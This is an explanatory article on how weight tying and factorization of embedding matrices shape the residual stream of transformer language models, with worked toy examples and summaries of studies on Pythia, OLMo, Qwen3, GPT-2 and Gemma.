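# How tied and factorized embeddings shape the residual stream of language models

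## How a language model turns tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The network only does arithmetic on vectors, which are lists of numbers, so an embedding matrix first turns each token into a vector. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the last vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary.

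Designers can use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, which is called weight tying. They can also build a matrix by multiplying two thinner ones, which is called factorization. They usually do either to save parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But both choices also restrict the vectors that the rest of the network works with, which interpretability researchers study to try to find out what a model is computing.

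### From token to residual stream

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. These are stacks of layers in which the vector at each position depends only on the token at that position and the tokens before it. For example, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from 2026 built by Alibaba's Qwen team, has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, vectors of 2,560 numbers and 32 layers, according to its model card. Below, V is the vocabulary size and d is the length of the vectors.

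The embedding matrix, W_E, is a table with V rows and d columns. Every token has a row number, and the model copies out that row. The copy is the first value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer takes in the current vector, along with information from earlier positions, and computes an update of the same length d. After L updates the stream holds

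x_L = x_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_L

where x_0 is the row from W_E and the u's are the updates. Because the layers only add, x_0 stays in the sum all the way to the end, although later updates can cancel it or swamp it.

### From residual stream to prediction

A final normalization then brings the vector to a standard size. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) names the common method, RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates first. We call the normalized vector h.

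The unembedding matrix, W_U, has d rows and V columns, one column per token. Multiplying gives z = hW_U, a list of V scores, or logits. The softmax turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Turning vectors into predictions takes far more computation than turning tokens into vectors. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) point out in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* that the input side retrieves only the rows it needs, while the output side evaluates the full vocabulary at every step, which takes about V × d multiplications. For Qwen3.5-4B, that is about 636 million multiplications per generated token.

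A toy model with four tokens, vectors of two numbers and two layers is small enough to work through by hand. Say the current token is "cat" and its row in W_E is (1, 2). The first layer adds (2, −3) and the second adds (4, 2), so the residual stream ends at (7, 1). The root mean square of 7 and 1 is 5, and with both gains equal to 1 the normalized vector is h = (1.4, 0.2). Multiplying by W_U and applying the softmax gives:

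| Next token | Column of W_U | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (−1, 2) | −1 | 0.01 |
| cat | (1, −2) | 1 | 0.09 |
| sat | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.66 |
| mat | (1, 3) | 2 | 0.24 |

If the stream had ended at (14, 2) the prediction would be the same, since the normalization divides the doubling out again.

### Angles, lengths and directions

Each logit in the table is a dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For "sat" that is 1.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 3. A dot product depends on both the angle between two vectors and their lengths. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths, so it depends only on the angle and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Many studies of embeddings report cosines, but the softmax uses dot products, so cosines alone don't determine the model's predictions. For example, doubling the column for "mat" to (2, 6)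 would raise its logit to 4 and make it the top prediction without changing its direction.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains. W_U has d rows, so its rank is at most d, and the logits cannot vary in more than d independent ways. Two numbers determine all four logits in the toy model, and 2,560 numbers determine all 248,320 logits in Qwen3.5-4B. Researchers use the term "softmax bottleneck" for this limit together with its effect on the training signal that comes back through W_U.

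The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches vectors along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, so it doesn't distinguish a direction the matrix barely stretches from one it stretches a lot. The toy W_U has singular values of about 4.25 and 2.63. Moving h by one unit along the stronger direction moves the list of logits by about 4.25 units, and moving it by one unit along the weaker direction moves the list by about 2.63. A large matrix can have full rank and still have a few singular values that are much larger than the rest, in which case it behaves much like a matrix of lower rank.

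### What the softmax ignores

Add the same number c to every logit. Each exponential in the softmax picks up a factor exp(c), on the top and in every term of the sum below, and the factor cancels:

exp(z_i + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so toy logits of 9, 11, 13 and 12 give the same probabilities as −1, 1, 3 and 2.

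Kadav and colleagues work out a consequence of this for W_U. Subtracting the same vector a from every column of W_U lowers every logit by the dot product of a and h, so the predictions stay the same for any h. In the toy model, the average column is (0.75, 1), and subtracting it lowers all four logits by 1.25. The predictions do not change, but the cosine similarity between the columns for "sat" and "mat" drops from 0.71 to 0.12. The angles between unembedding vectors therefore depend partly on something that the predictions do not determine.

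The invariance holds in real models. Kadav and colleagues shifted the output matrices of several language models and compared the predictions before and after by KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence was around one billionth or less for the models with an ordinary softmax output. But rounding the weights breaks the equivalence. When they compressed the output matrix of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 4 bits per weight by simple rounding, the divergence from the original model was 1.23 without a shift and 0.35 with the best shift they found, four times the average column.

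Some models have an extra step that breaks the invariance for raw scores. According to documentation from Facebook Research, Gemma 4 soft-caps its final logits at 30, replacing each score z with 30 × tanh(z/30). After the cap, raw scores of 0 and 10 are about 9.6 apart. Adding 20 to both raw scores reduces that gap to about 5.4, so the probabilities change. Adding the same constant to every score after the cap would still leave the probabilities unchanged, but shifting the columns of W_U changes the scores before the cap.

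### Tying and factorization

Weight tying means

W_U = W_Eᵀ

where the ᵀ flips rows into columns. Each token then has one vector, which the model copies into the stream when the token is in the text and multiplies with h when the token is a candidate for what comes next. In the toy model "cat" enters as (1, 2) but has the output column (1, −2), and the cosine similarity between the two is −0.6. An untied model is free to do that. A tied model has to settle on a single vector.

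Tying also means that the table can't be shifted without affecting the layers. Subtracting a from every row of a shared table is still harmless in the output multiplication, but it changes every token's input vector, so the layers compute something else. Phi-4-mini is a tied model, so Kadav and colleagues had to keep the original table for the input and shift a separate copy for the output. With the copy compressed to 4 bits, the weights grew from 7.17 to 7.47 GiB.

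Weight tying goes back to two papers from 2017, one by Press and Wolf and one by Inan and colleagues. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) recount in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that both teams found that sharing one matrix between the input and output embeddings improved the predictions of recurrent networks, then the main language models, and reduced the parameter count. Tying then became standard in transformer language models, including GPT-2 and BERT.

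Factorization means

W_E = AB

where A has V rows and r columns, B has r rows and d columns, and r is smaller than d. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, a proposal for a different kind of input table, traces the form to ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT that Lan and colleagues published in 2020. Every token vector is now a mixture of the same r rows of B, so the rank of W_E is at most r and all the tokens enter the residual stream inside an r-dimensional slice of it, while the table shrinks from Vd numbers to Vr + rd. Designers can factorize W_U in the same way, and then the cap on rank applies to the logits.

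### How many parameters are at stake

The case for tying is strongest in small models. Pythia is a family of research models from EleutherAI, none of them tied, and Lopardo and colleagues counted how much of each model the two matrices take up:

| Model | d | Both matrices | Share of all parameters | Saving from tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 51.4M | 73.4% | 25.8M |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 77.2M | 48.3% | 38.6M |
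| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 103.0M | 25.1% | 51.5M |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 206.0M | 20.6% | 103.0M |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 257.4M | 9.2% | 128.8M |

The share falls because the two matrices grow in proportion to d, while the weights inside each layer grow roughly with d squared, and larger models also tend to have more layers. Tying would shrink the smallest Pythia model from 70.4 to 44.7 million parameters, but it would shrink the 2.8B model by less than 5%.

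These figures probably understate how many parameters a small model saves today by sharing one table, because vocabularies have grown. Pythia's has about 50,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-4B has the same d as Pythia-2.8B but about five times the vocabulary, and its one table holds roughly 636 million parameters, about a sixth of the model. A second table would add the same number again.

### Which models tie

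Qwen3, the generation before Qwen3.5, fits the parameter argument closely. Lopardo and colleagues report that its 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models tie their embeddings and those from 8B upwards do not. Llama looks similar. Llama 3 has separate matrices, while Shravan lists the later and smaller Llama 3.2 as tied, along with SmolLM2 and Gemma 3. DeepSeek-V3 does not tie its embeddings, and neither do OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 at any size.

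Gemma does not fit the size rule. The Facebook Research documentation describes tied embeddings in every Gemma 4 model it covers, up to the 31B model. The Gemma Team's parameter table is consistent with this, listing a single vocabulary table of 1.41 billion parameters for the 31B model. Untying would make that model less than 5% larger, so size alone can hardly explain the decision to tie.

Other releases from 2026 also show that small models often tie their embeddings and large ones often do not, with exceptions in both groups. The best overview is Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a growing collection of model fact sheets based on technical reports and public configuration files (Raschka, *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*). It lists tied embeddings for two small models, a 1B model from Cisco in July and the 3.9B Domyn Edge in October, but also for IBM's 30B Granite 4.1 from April.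 One Granite embedding table has about 411 million parameters, or 1.4% of the model. The gallery lists untied embeddings for a 33B coding model from October and, more surprisingly, a 3B model from February. Most of the fact sheets, including those for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, do not mention tying, so the gallery doesn't show how common it is. A model's configuration file is a more reliable guide to whether it ties its embeddings than its size.

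The gallery also lists changes to the residual stream itself, which may matter more for interpretability than which models tie their embeddings. DeepSeek V4 and Tencent's Hy4 replace the single running sum with hyper-connections, which carry several parallel streams and mix them. Kimi K3 uses attention residuals, in which layers weight the outputs of earlier blocks instead of just adding them up. The two smallest Gemma 4 models have per-layer embeddings. According to Raschka, every layer in these models looks up its own small vector for the current token, scales it according to the current state and adds it to the stream. In the E4B model, these extra tables hold 2.82 billion parameters, compared with 670 million in the main embedding table. So even in a tied model, a token's identity can enter the stream through tables other than W_E. Lopardo and colleagues studied only models with a plain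 single stream, so their results may not carry over to these newer designs.

An untied model with full-size embedding matrices can learn input vectors that suit its first layers and, separately, output vectors that suit its last. Tying makes the model use the same vectors to start the residual stream and to score its final state. Factorization restricts the input vectors, the output vectors, or both to fewer dimensions. These constraints may affect how evenly the intermediate vectors spread over the available directions and whether a few coordinates come to dominate. They may also affect how to interpret tools such as the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and W_U to an intermediate state to see which tokens score highest. If the stream starts from the same vectors that W_U uses for scoring, the top tokens in early layers could reflect a developing prediction or just the input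 token.

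## What sharing one embedding matrix forces the network to do

With tied embeddings, a token has the same vector as an input and as a possible next token. Because a word rarely follows itself, the layers in between have to turn the current token's vector into one that has a high dot product with the vectors of likely next tokens.

### The direct path

The final residual stream is a sum that still contains the original embedding x_0, and multiplying a sum by W_U is the same as multiplying each part and adding up the results. Let r be the root mean square that the final normalization divides by, and fold the learned gains into W_U. Then the logits are

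z = (x_0W_U + u_1W_U + … + u_LW_U) / r

The first term is the direct path, in which the token's embedding skips every layer and goes to the unembedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) isolated it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by considering a transformer with no layers. Such a model's output depends only on the current token, so it can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. The same term appears in every deeper transformer, where they found that it often helps with pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

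The direct path gives token j a score of e_i·w_j after token i, where e_i is the embedding of token i, w_j is the column of W_U for token j, and the division by r is left out. In an untied model, "Obama" after "Barack" scores e_Barack·w_Obama, while "Barack" after "Obama" scores e_Obama·w_Barack. The two scores use four separate vectors, so one can be high and the other low. Tying makes w_j equal to e_j, so the score becomes e_i·e_j. A dot product doesn't depend on the order of its two vectors, so the two scores are equal.

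### Symmetry and self-prediction

Suppose two tokens have embeddings of length 1, e_New = (1, 0) and e_York = (0.8, 0.6). With tied embeddings and no layers, "York" after "New" scores 0.8, and so does "New" after "York". Each token scores 1 after itself, so the model's top prediction after "New" is another "New".

The two vectors are equally long, so the final normalization multiplies all four scores by the same factor and doesn't help. The learned gains preserve the symmetry too, because each one multiplies the same coordinate of both vectors.

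The text such a model would generate is symmetric too. The probability of j after i is exp(e_i·e_j)/Z_i, where Z_i is the softmax total for token i. In a long sample, each token i appears in proportion to Z_i, which cancels the denominator, so the pair "i j" appears in proportion to exp(e_i·e_j). This value is the same for "j i", so "York New" would be exactly as common as "New York".

Self-prediction follows from how dot products work. If all embedding vectors have the same length, no vector scores higher against e_i than e_i itself, because none is at a smaller angle to it. If lengths differ, a longer vector in a similar direction can score higher. Doubling e_York to (1.6, 1.2), for example, would give "York" a score of 1.6 after "New", compared with 1 for "New". But changing the lengths can't do this for every token at once, because the token with the longest vector still scores at least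 as high after itself as any other token does.

Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, noticed the problem in word2vec, an early method that learns word vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. The word "dog" seldom occurs near another "dog", so a model with one vector v per word would need a low value of v·v. This value can't be negative, but it can be small, and the softmax depends only on scores relative to other words, so Goldberg and Levy were slightly too strong in calling this impossible.

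Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, the preprint of their 2017 paper on tying, tested tying in models with and without layers between the input and output embeddings. Word2vec has no such layers, so the direct path is the whole model. Tying made its vectors worse on all five benchmarks that compare word similarities with human judgments. On MEN, for example, the correlation fell from 0.66 for the ordinary input vectors to 0.50. Tying did improve the LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Press and Wolf attribute the difference to the LSTM layers, which decouple the input from the output.

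### How a linear map repairs it

The simplest repair is to multiply the embedding by a d × d matrix M before scoring it. The score of j after i becomes e_iM·e_j, which no longer has to be symmetric. A quarter turn is enough for the toy example. It sends (a, b) to (−b, a), so "New" becomes (0, 1) and "York" becomes (−0.6, 0.8):

| Current token, next token | Tied, no layers | Tied, with a quarter turn |
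|---|---|---|
| New, New | 1 | 0 |
| New, York | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| York, New | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| York, York | 1 | 0 |

"York" is now the top prediction after "New", and "New" after "York" scores well below zero. A quarter turn makes every vector perpendicular to its original direction, so each token's score for predicting itself is zero, and any token with a positive score ranks above it. An untied model could produce the same scores without any layers, with the output columns (0, −1) for "New" and (0.6, −0.8) for "York".

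Press and Wolf tried a trainable matrix of this kind in front of the output layer of a small LSTM, with a penalty that kept the matrix small. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, on a standard collection of newspaper text:

| Small LSTM | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Untied | 114.5 |
| Tied | 112.4 |
| Untied, with the matrix | 111.7 |
| Tied, with the matrix | 100.9 |

The matrix helped much more with tying than without, as expected if it frees the final state from having to lie in the same space as the input vectors. But the penalty also reduces overfitting, and the matrix did not help larger models that already used dropout, which reduces overfitting too. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from decoupling. *Deep Residual Output Layers for Neural Language Generation* (2019) kept the idea, treating a tied output as a learned linear map between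 the hidden state and the embedding table.

A linear map M can't do everything that untying can. M has d² parameters, whereas a separate W_U has V × d. If two tokens have the same embedding, any M maps them to the same vector.

### What the early layers have to do

A standard transformer has no separate matrix M, so its layers must turn the current token's embedding into a prediction of the next token. They have to do this by addition, because the original embedding stays in the stream. To turn "New" from (1, 0) into (0, 1), the layers must add (−1, 1), where the −1 cancels the current token and the 1 points towards the next one. Alternatively, later updates can be large enough to outweigh the original embedding.

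Each layer has two parts that could do this. Attention heads copy information between positions, and an MLP, a small network with a nonlinear step, then processes each position separately. A head that attends only to its own position is a linear map, so even a model without MLPs could build something like M. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of cancellation in both parts. Some heads attend mostly to the current token and write back roughly its negative, and some MLP neurons write roughly the opposite of what they respond to. They suggested that these components free up space in the residual stream.

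The best evidence that the first MLP acts as a second embedding comes from GPT-2 Small, a tied model with 12 layers. Earlier studies had found that later layers often rely more on the first MLP's output than on the embedding itself to identify the token at a position. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, therefore ran the first MLP on each token with attention switched off and called the result the token's "effective embedding". They also subtracted the original embedding from the residual stream right after the first MLP, on 3,000 web documents, and the average loss went from 3.047 to 3.044. So after the first layer, the model does just as well without the original embedding and its direct path to the output.

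The effective embedding is still an approximation. When McDougall and colleagues made one late attention head rely on it to identify important earlier tokens, the head's attention to them typically dropped by 0.09, from an average of 0.21. Letting all the earlier layers process the token, still without context, reduced the drop to 0.06. So later layers keep changing how the stream represents a token.

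When the model is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text, that head lowers the word's score. McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations, one of which is that such heads counteract the self-prediction that tying causes. The strongest examples they found were all in tied models, and the head mostly doesn't lower the scores of function words like "of" and "the", whose vectors are short and so have low self-scores. But similar heads exist in untied models, and the other two explanations account for the function words equally well.

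Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, give good reason to doubt that the first MLP does this job because of tying. They left the embeddings intact and searched the other weights of GPT-2 models and the untied Pythia models for the smallest set that still makes bigram predictions when the rest are set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough at every model size, and more of them were in the first MLP than in any other component. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings reproduced bigram predictions with a correlation of 0.96.

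Chang and Bergen also compared each layer's states with the input embeddings and with the final states, by fitting a linear map between the two sets of vectors and taking the median angle by which the map rotates. In GPT-2 large, the first layer reduced the angle to the final states from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees, a bigger change than later layers typically make. The untied Pythia-160M showed the same early rotation. An untied model could store bigrams in its direct path, but it apparently uses the first layer for them anyway. Tying makes some transformation necessary, but training on next-token prediction seems to produce one with or without tying.

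The first layer doesn't fully remove the input token's embedding, e_i, from the residual stream. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) found that intermediate states in the tied Gemma-2-2B matched the input token better than the next token until about layer 17 of 26. This is compatible with a large early rotation, since a state can move far and still have a strong component along e_i. Lys and colleagues also trained small GPT-2-style models in which one layer scales down the incoming stream before adding its update. Doing this at the first layer consistently lowered the validation loss. When they let the model learn where to do it, though, it settled on the last layer, and the benchmark gains were well under one point. The leftover embedding is probably only a minor problem.

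### Three ways for input and output to agree

The common description of a tied model's input and output as sharing "the same space" can mean three things, and tying guarantees only two of them.

The plainest is shared parameters, W_U = W_Eᵀ.

Another is that each token's embedding e_i and unembedding w_i point in the same direction. Tying guarantees this. An untied model could also learn it, but Pythia does so only in part. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, compared W_E and W_U in Pythia models from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using an index from 0 to 1 that combines three measures of similarity. The models scored between 0.23 and 0.35, far above independently initialized matrices and far below tied ones. Even these scores may overstate how well the directions agree, because two of the three measures compare how tokens are arranged relative to each other and do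 not change if one whole matrix is rotated. Elhage and colleagues compared directions more directly by analyzing embeddings and unembeddings together, and found some dimensions that both use and others that only one uses.

Encoding and decoding agree most strongly when decoding inverts encoding. In the toy example, an exact inverse would give each token a score of 1 when it is the input and 0 when the other token is. This requires output columns of (1, −1.33) for "New" and (0, 1.67) for "York", each of which has a cosine of only 0.6 with its token's embedding. Tying therefore rules out an exact inverse here, because it forces each token's input and output directions to be the same.

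With a real vocabulary, no W_U can do this for every token, because a V × V table of scores with rank d can't be the identity. But W_UW_E can still equal the d × d identity matrix. In that case, turning a state into V scores and then adding up the token embeddings weighted by those scores returns the original state. Under tying, this round trip multiplies the state by W_EᵀW_E, which scales each singular direction of W_E by the square of its singular value. In the toy example, the two factors are 1.8 and 0.2. An exact inverse needs every factor to be 1, and nothing in ordinary training pushes them toward 1. A variant called pseudo-inverse tying enforces the inverse relation instead of the shared directions.

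Tied decoding often still returns the right token. If all the embeddings have the same length, each one scores highest against itself, so the top token is correct even though the scores are distorted. Elhage and colleagues warn against expecting the unembedding to undo the embedding, since it is used to predict the next token.

### When one table suits the data

The layers can fix symmetry and self-prediction, but they can't separate two tokens that have exactly the same row in a shared table. The model would treat them identically in its input and always give them equal scores in its output. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, build their case against indiscriminate tying on a similar point. The distributional hypothesis is the old idea in linguistics that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Their argument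 runs as follows:

1. If two tokens are equally probable in every context, an optimal model gives them the same output vector.
2. If swapping one token for another never changes the predictions for the words around it, an optimal model gives them nearby input vectors.
3. The distributional hypothesis, in its strong form, says that these are the same pairs of tokens. "Empty" and "full" are roughly such a pair. Either can complete "the glass of water is half", and either leaves "glass" as a good guess for what is half empty or half full.
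4. So where the hypothesis holds, one table can serve both purposes. Where it fails, tying may require the same two vectors to be close together and far apart.

In the proof of the first premise, equal probabilities mean equal logits, so h·(w_u − w_v) = 0 for every final state h. If the final states span all d dimensions, only w_u = w_v satisfies this. But the proof requires the optimal model to match the true probabilities exactly, which may be impossible when V is much larger than d.

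The second premise has a bigger problem. Bertolotti and Cazzola prove it for a single simplified attention layer, and their theorem bounds the distance between the two input vectors by twice the size of a matrix that contains one of them as a row. This bound holds for any two tokens, related or not, because two vectors can never be further apart than the sum of their lengths. The premise still holds for their simplified layer if the contexts are varied enough, because an earlier step in the proof shows that the final states must be equal in every context, which then forces the two input vectors to be equal. In a real transformer, equal final states don't require equal input vectors, because the first MLP can map different embeddings to the same point.

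Bertolotti and Cazzola tested this with a puzzle in which a small transformer fills in a missing binary digit, given the other digits and whether the number of ones is even or odd. Each digit has two interchangeable symbols. The hypothesis holds for the symbols for 1, which are equally common, but fails for the symbols for 0, because one is nine times as common as the other. With embeddings of only four numbers, the untied model behaved as predicted: the symbols in each pair moved closer together in the input table, but only the symbols for 1 did so in the output table. The tied model was slightly less accurate than the untied one. When the experiment kept only the pair for 1, the tied model learned faster and did slightly better than the untied model. When it kept only the pair for 0, the untied model did much better.

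The untied model's advantage disappeared, however, in a slightly larger transformer with two layers and embeddings of 32 numbers. Bertolotti and Cazzola think the extra parameters let the tied model compensate. The two symbols for 0 differ in frequency by the same factor everywhere, so their logits only need to differ by a constant, ln 9 or about 2.2. The model can produce this difference by reserving one direction in which every final state has the same component. Reserving one direction takes up much less of the model's capacity when there are 32 than when there are four. Many near-synonyms in real text probably differ in the same way, with one word rarer than the other.

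The opposite mismatch looks harder to fix, and the puzzle doesn't include it. In a log of fair coin flips where H pays one player and T pays the other, H and T are always equally probable, so by the first premise they need the same output vector. But a tied model that gave them identical vectors could not determine who gets paid. The model would have to give them vectors that differ along some direction, then remove that direction from the final state. The final states would then not span all d dimensions, which violates the first premise. Bertolotti and Cazzola consider such a failure extremely unlikely, because a slight perturbation would restore the missing dimension. But that perturbation would also change the predictions very little, so a trained model could come very close to this solution.

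*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, presented at a 2026 conference, offers a newer theory that doesn't assume an optimal model. It derives formulas for the weights by approximating the gradients early in training. Each set of weights combines statistics on which token follows which, which tokens are interchangeable, and which contexts tokens appear in. Interchangeability works in both directions, so a shared table can represent it directly. A tied model has to get word order from its layers because word order works in only one direction.

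Bertolotti and Cazzola advise tying embeddings only when the distributional hypothesis holds, though they admit that checking this for a real dataset may be infeasible. Their argument is most convincing for models with few dimensions and little capacity between the input and output embeddings, but small models also save the largest share of their parameters by tying.

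## Whether the input role or the output role shapes a shared matrix

In decoder-only models, the output role shapes a tied matrix more than the input role does. The evidence for this is fairly good, but there is much less evidence about why it happens or whether it makes models worse.

### Two gradients on one table

Training moves each number in a model against its gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. The loss at one position is −log p_c, where p_c is the probability the model gives to the token c that comes next. A tied model uses the same table for input and output, so by the chain rule the table's gradient is the sum of the gradients from the two uses.

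On the output side, the logit of token j is h·e_j. Differentiating the loss with respect to that logit gives p_j, minus 1 if j is the correct token. Summed over all positions t in a batch, row j receives

output gradient of row j = Σ_t (p_tj − [j = c_t]) h_t

where the square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. On the input side, let δ_t be the gradient of the loss with respect to x_0, the vector that enters the residual stream at position t. It comes back through all the layers and includes the losses at later positions that attend to t. Row j receives

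input gradient of row j = Σ δ_t, over the positions t where token j stands

Say the text is "cat mat", and after "cat" the model reaches the toy state from earlier, h = (1.4, 0.2), with the same four probabilities:

| Row | Error in probability | Output gradient | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.01 | (0.02, 0.00) | (0, 0) |
| cat | 0.09 | (0.12, 0.02) | δ |
| sat | 0.66 | (0.92, 0.13) | (0, 0) |
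| mat | −0.76 | (−1.06, −0.15) | (0, 0) |

A training step on the output gradient moves the row for "mat" towards h and every other row away from it. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the output path changes every row at every step. The input path changes only the row for "cat". Lagzian, Halvachi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AF-Muon*, which proposes an optimizer for tied models, that training software adds the two gradients before the optimizer uses them. The optimizer therefore can't treat the two gradients differently.

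Large batches reduce this contrast. OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about two million tokens per step and has a vocabulary of about 50,000. Common tokens appear thousands of times in each batch, so mainly the rows of rare tokens receive no input gradient.

In 2017, Press and Wolf concluded from these update rules that a tied embedding evolves more like an untied model's output embedding than like its input embedding. In their recurrent networks, the tied embedding also scored about the same as the untied output embedding on word-similarity tests. In 2026, Lopardo and colleagues looked for the same pattern in transformers with at least a billion parameters.

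### What a tied matrix resembles

Two separately trained models develop different coordinate systems, so their vectors can't be compared directly. Lopardo and colleagues therefore fitted two maps from one table to the other, one that could only rotate or reflect the vectors, which preserves lengths and angles, and one that could be any linear map, chosen by least squares. For each map, they then computed the cosine between each token's mapped vector and its vector in the other table, and averaged over tokens.

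They did this for two pairs of models. The first was the tied OLMo-1B and OLMo-1B-0724, a later untied version. The second was the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B and the untied Pythia-2.8B, which have similar architectures and the same training data.

| Tables compared | OLMo, rotation | OLMo, linear | GPT-Neo/Pythia, rotation | GPT-Neo/Pythia, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied output and tied | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
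| Untied input and tied | 0.420 | 0.525 | 0.376 | 0.507 |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.440 | 0.574 | 0.456 | 0.518 |

In both pairs, the tied table is clearly closer to the untied output table. However, a linear map between vectors of length 2,048 has about four million adjustable entries, so fitting one produces some agreement between any two tables. For random tables of OLMo's size, the average cosine after fitting would be about 0.2, which makes 0.525 weaker evidence of similarity than it appears.

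Without a fitted map, the cosines between different models were all close to zero, as expected for models that don't share a coordinate system. But the average cosine between a token's input vector and its output vector in the same untied model was also close to zero: 0.012 for OLMo and −0.001 for Pythia. Those two tables share a coordinate system, so the vectors are roughly perpendicular. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports the same for several untied models. This supports the suspicion that Saldaña Ulloa's index overstates how well the directions agree in Pythia.

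Lopardo and colleagues also used a measure that needs no map between the tables. For each token, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each table and calculated the share that the two tables had in common. This measure can also compare Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-8B, whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

| Tables compared | OLMo | Qwen3 | GPT-Neo/Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied output and tied | 0.733 | 0.710 | 0.408 |
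| Untied input and tied | 0.496 | 0.366 | 0.372 |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.455 | 0.366 | 0.611 |

In the OLMo and Qwen3 results, the tied table shares far more neighbours with a different model's output table than that model's own input and output tables share with each other.

GPT-Neo and Pythia don't follow this pattern. Pythia's input and output tables are closer to each other than either is to GPT-Neo's tied table, and this also holds on a measure that compares the whole network of neighbours. This is probably because the models' different tokenizers and other differences matter more than whether a table is used for input or output. The tied table is still closer to Pythia's output table than to its input table, but the margin on neighbour overlap is only 0.036, and I wouldn't put much weight on that number alone.

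The other two comparisons also have confounds. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the Dolma dataset. One Qwen3 model has twice as many parameters as the other, and their training data may also differ, since Alibaba hasn't released it. Each table also comes from a single training run. But each comparison measures a tied table against both the input and output tables of the same untied model. Different data or a different size should make both of those tables less similar to the tied one, and it's hard to see why either would reduce the input table's similarity so much more. So the finding that the shared table resembles an output table is probably right for these models.

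### What happens early in training

The two tables of an untied model change at very different speeds. Lopardo and colleagues measured the average cosine between each token's vector at a checkpoint and the same vector at the start of training:

| Model | Checkpoint | Input table | Output table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B-0724 | step 20,000 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | step 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
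| Pythia-1B | end of training | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Most of the difference arises in the first few thousand steps, after which both tables change at similar rates.

The vector lengths are consistent with this. After 10,000 steps, the untied OLMo input vectors were still between about 0.8 and 1 long, close to where they started. In both the untied output table and the tied table, length rose with token frequency, then fell for the most common tokens.

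This slow start also complicates the comparison of tables. An input table that has barely changed since initialization still consists mostly of random numbers, which no table from another model could match, whatever shaped it. If some of that noise remains at the end of training, as it seems to in Pythia-1B, then part of the gap between 0.719 and 0.525 reflects noise in the input table rather than the tied table specializing in output.

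Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and separately recorded the sizes of the input and output gradients for the shared matrix. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output gradient accounted for about 70% of the total and the input gradient for about 30%.

Untied output tables probably drift faster because every row gets a gradient at every step and those gradients keep pointing in similar directions. I don't think this is the same effect, because AdamW, the standard optimizer, divides the step for each number by the recent size of its gradient. Multiplying every gradient of a separate output table by ten would therefore hardly change how fast the table moves. In a tied model, the relative size of the input and output gradients does matter, because they are added together before AdamW rescales anything.

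### Whether gradient size is the cause

If the output role wins because its gradient is larger, then enlarging the input gradient should make the shared table look more like an input table. Lopardo and colleagues tried this by multiplying the input gradient by a constant before adding it to the output gradient. They then compared the result with the untied OLMo tables at the same step:

| Step | Input gradient | Cosine with untied input | Cosine with untied output |
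|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | unchanged | 0.172 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | × 2 | 0.173 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | × 10 | 0.173 | 0.190 |
| 10,000 | unchanged | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| 10,000 | × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

They take this as confirmation that the imbalance is the cause. The changes go in the predicted direction but are tiny, and without repeated runs we can't tell a shift of 0.006 from ordinary variation between runs.

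The experiment may even count against the explanation. If the output gradient supplies 70% of the signal and the input gradient 30%, multiplying the input gradient by five raises its share to about 68% (150 out of 220), assuming the gradients otherwise stay the same size. The shared table should then have resembled the untied input table more than the untied output table, but it still resembled the output table much more.

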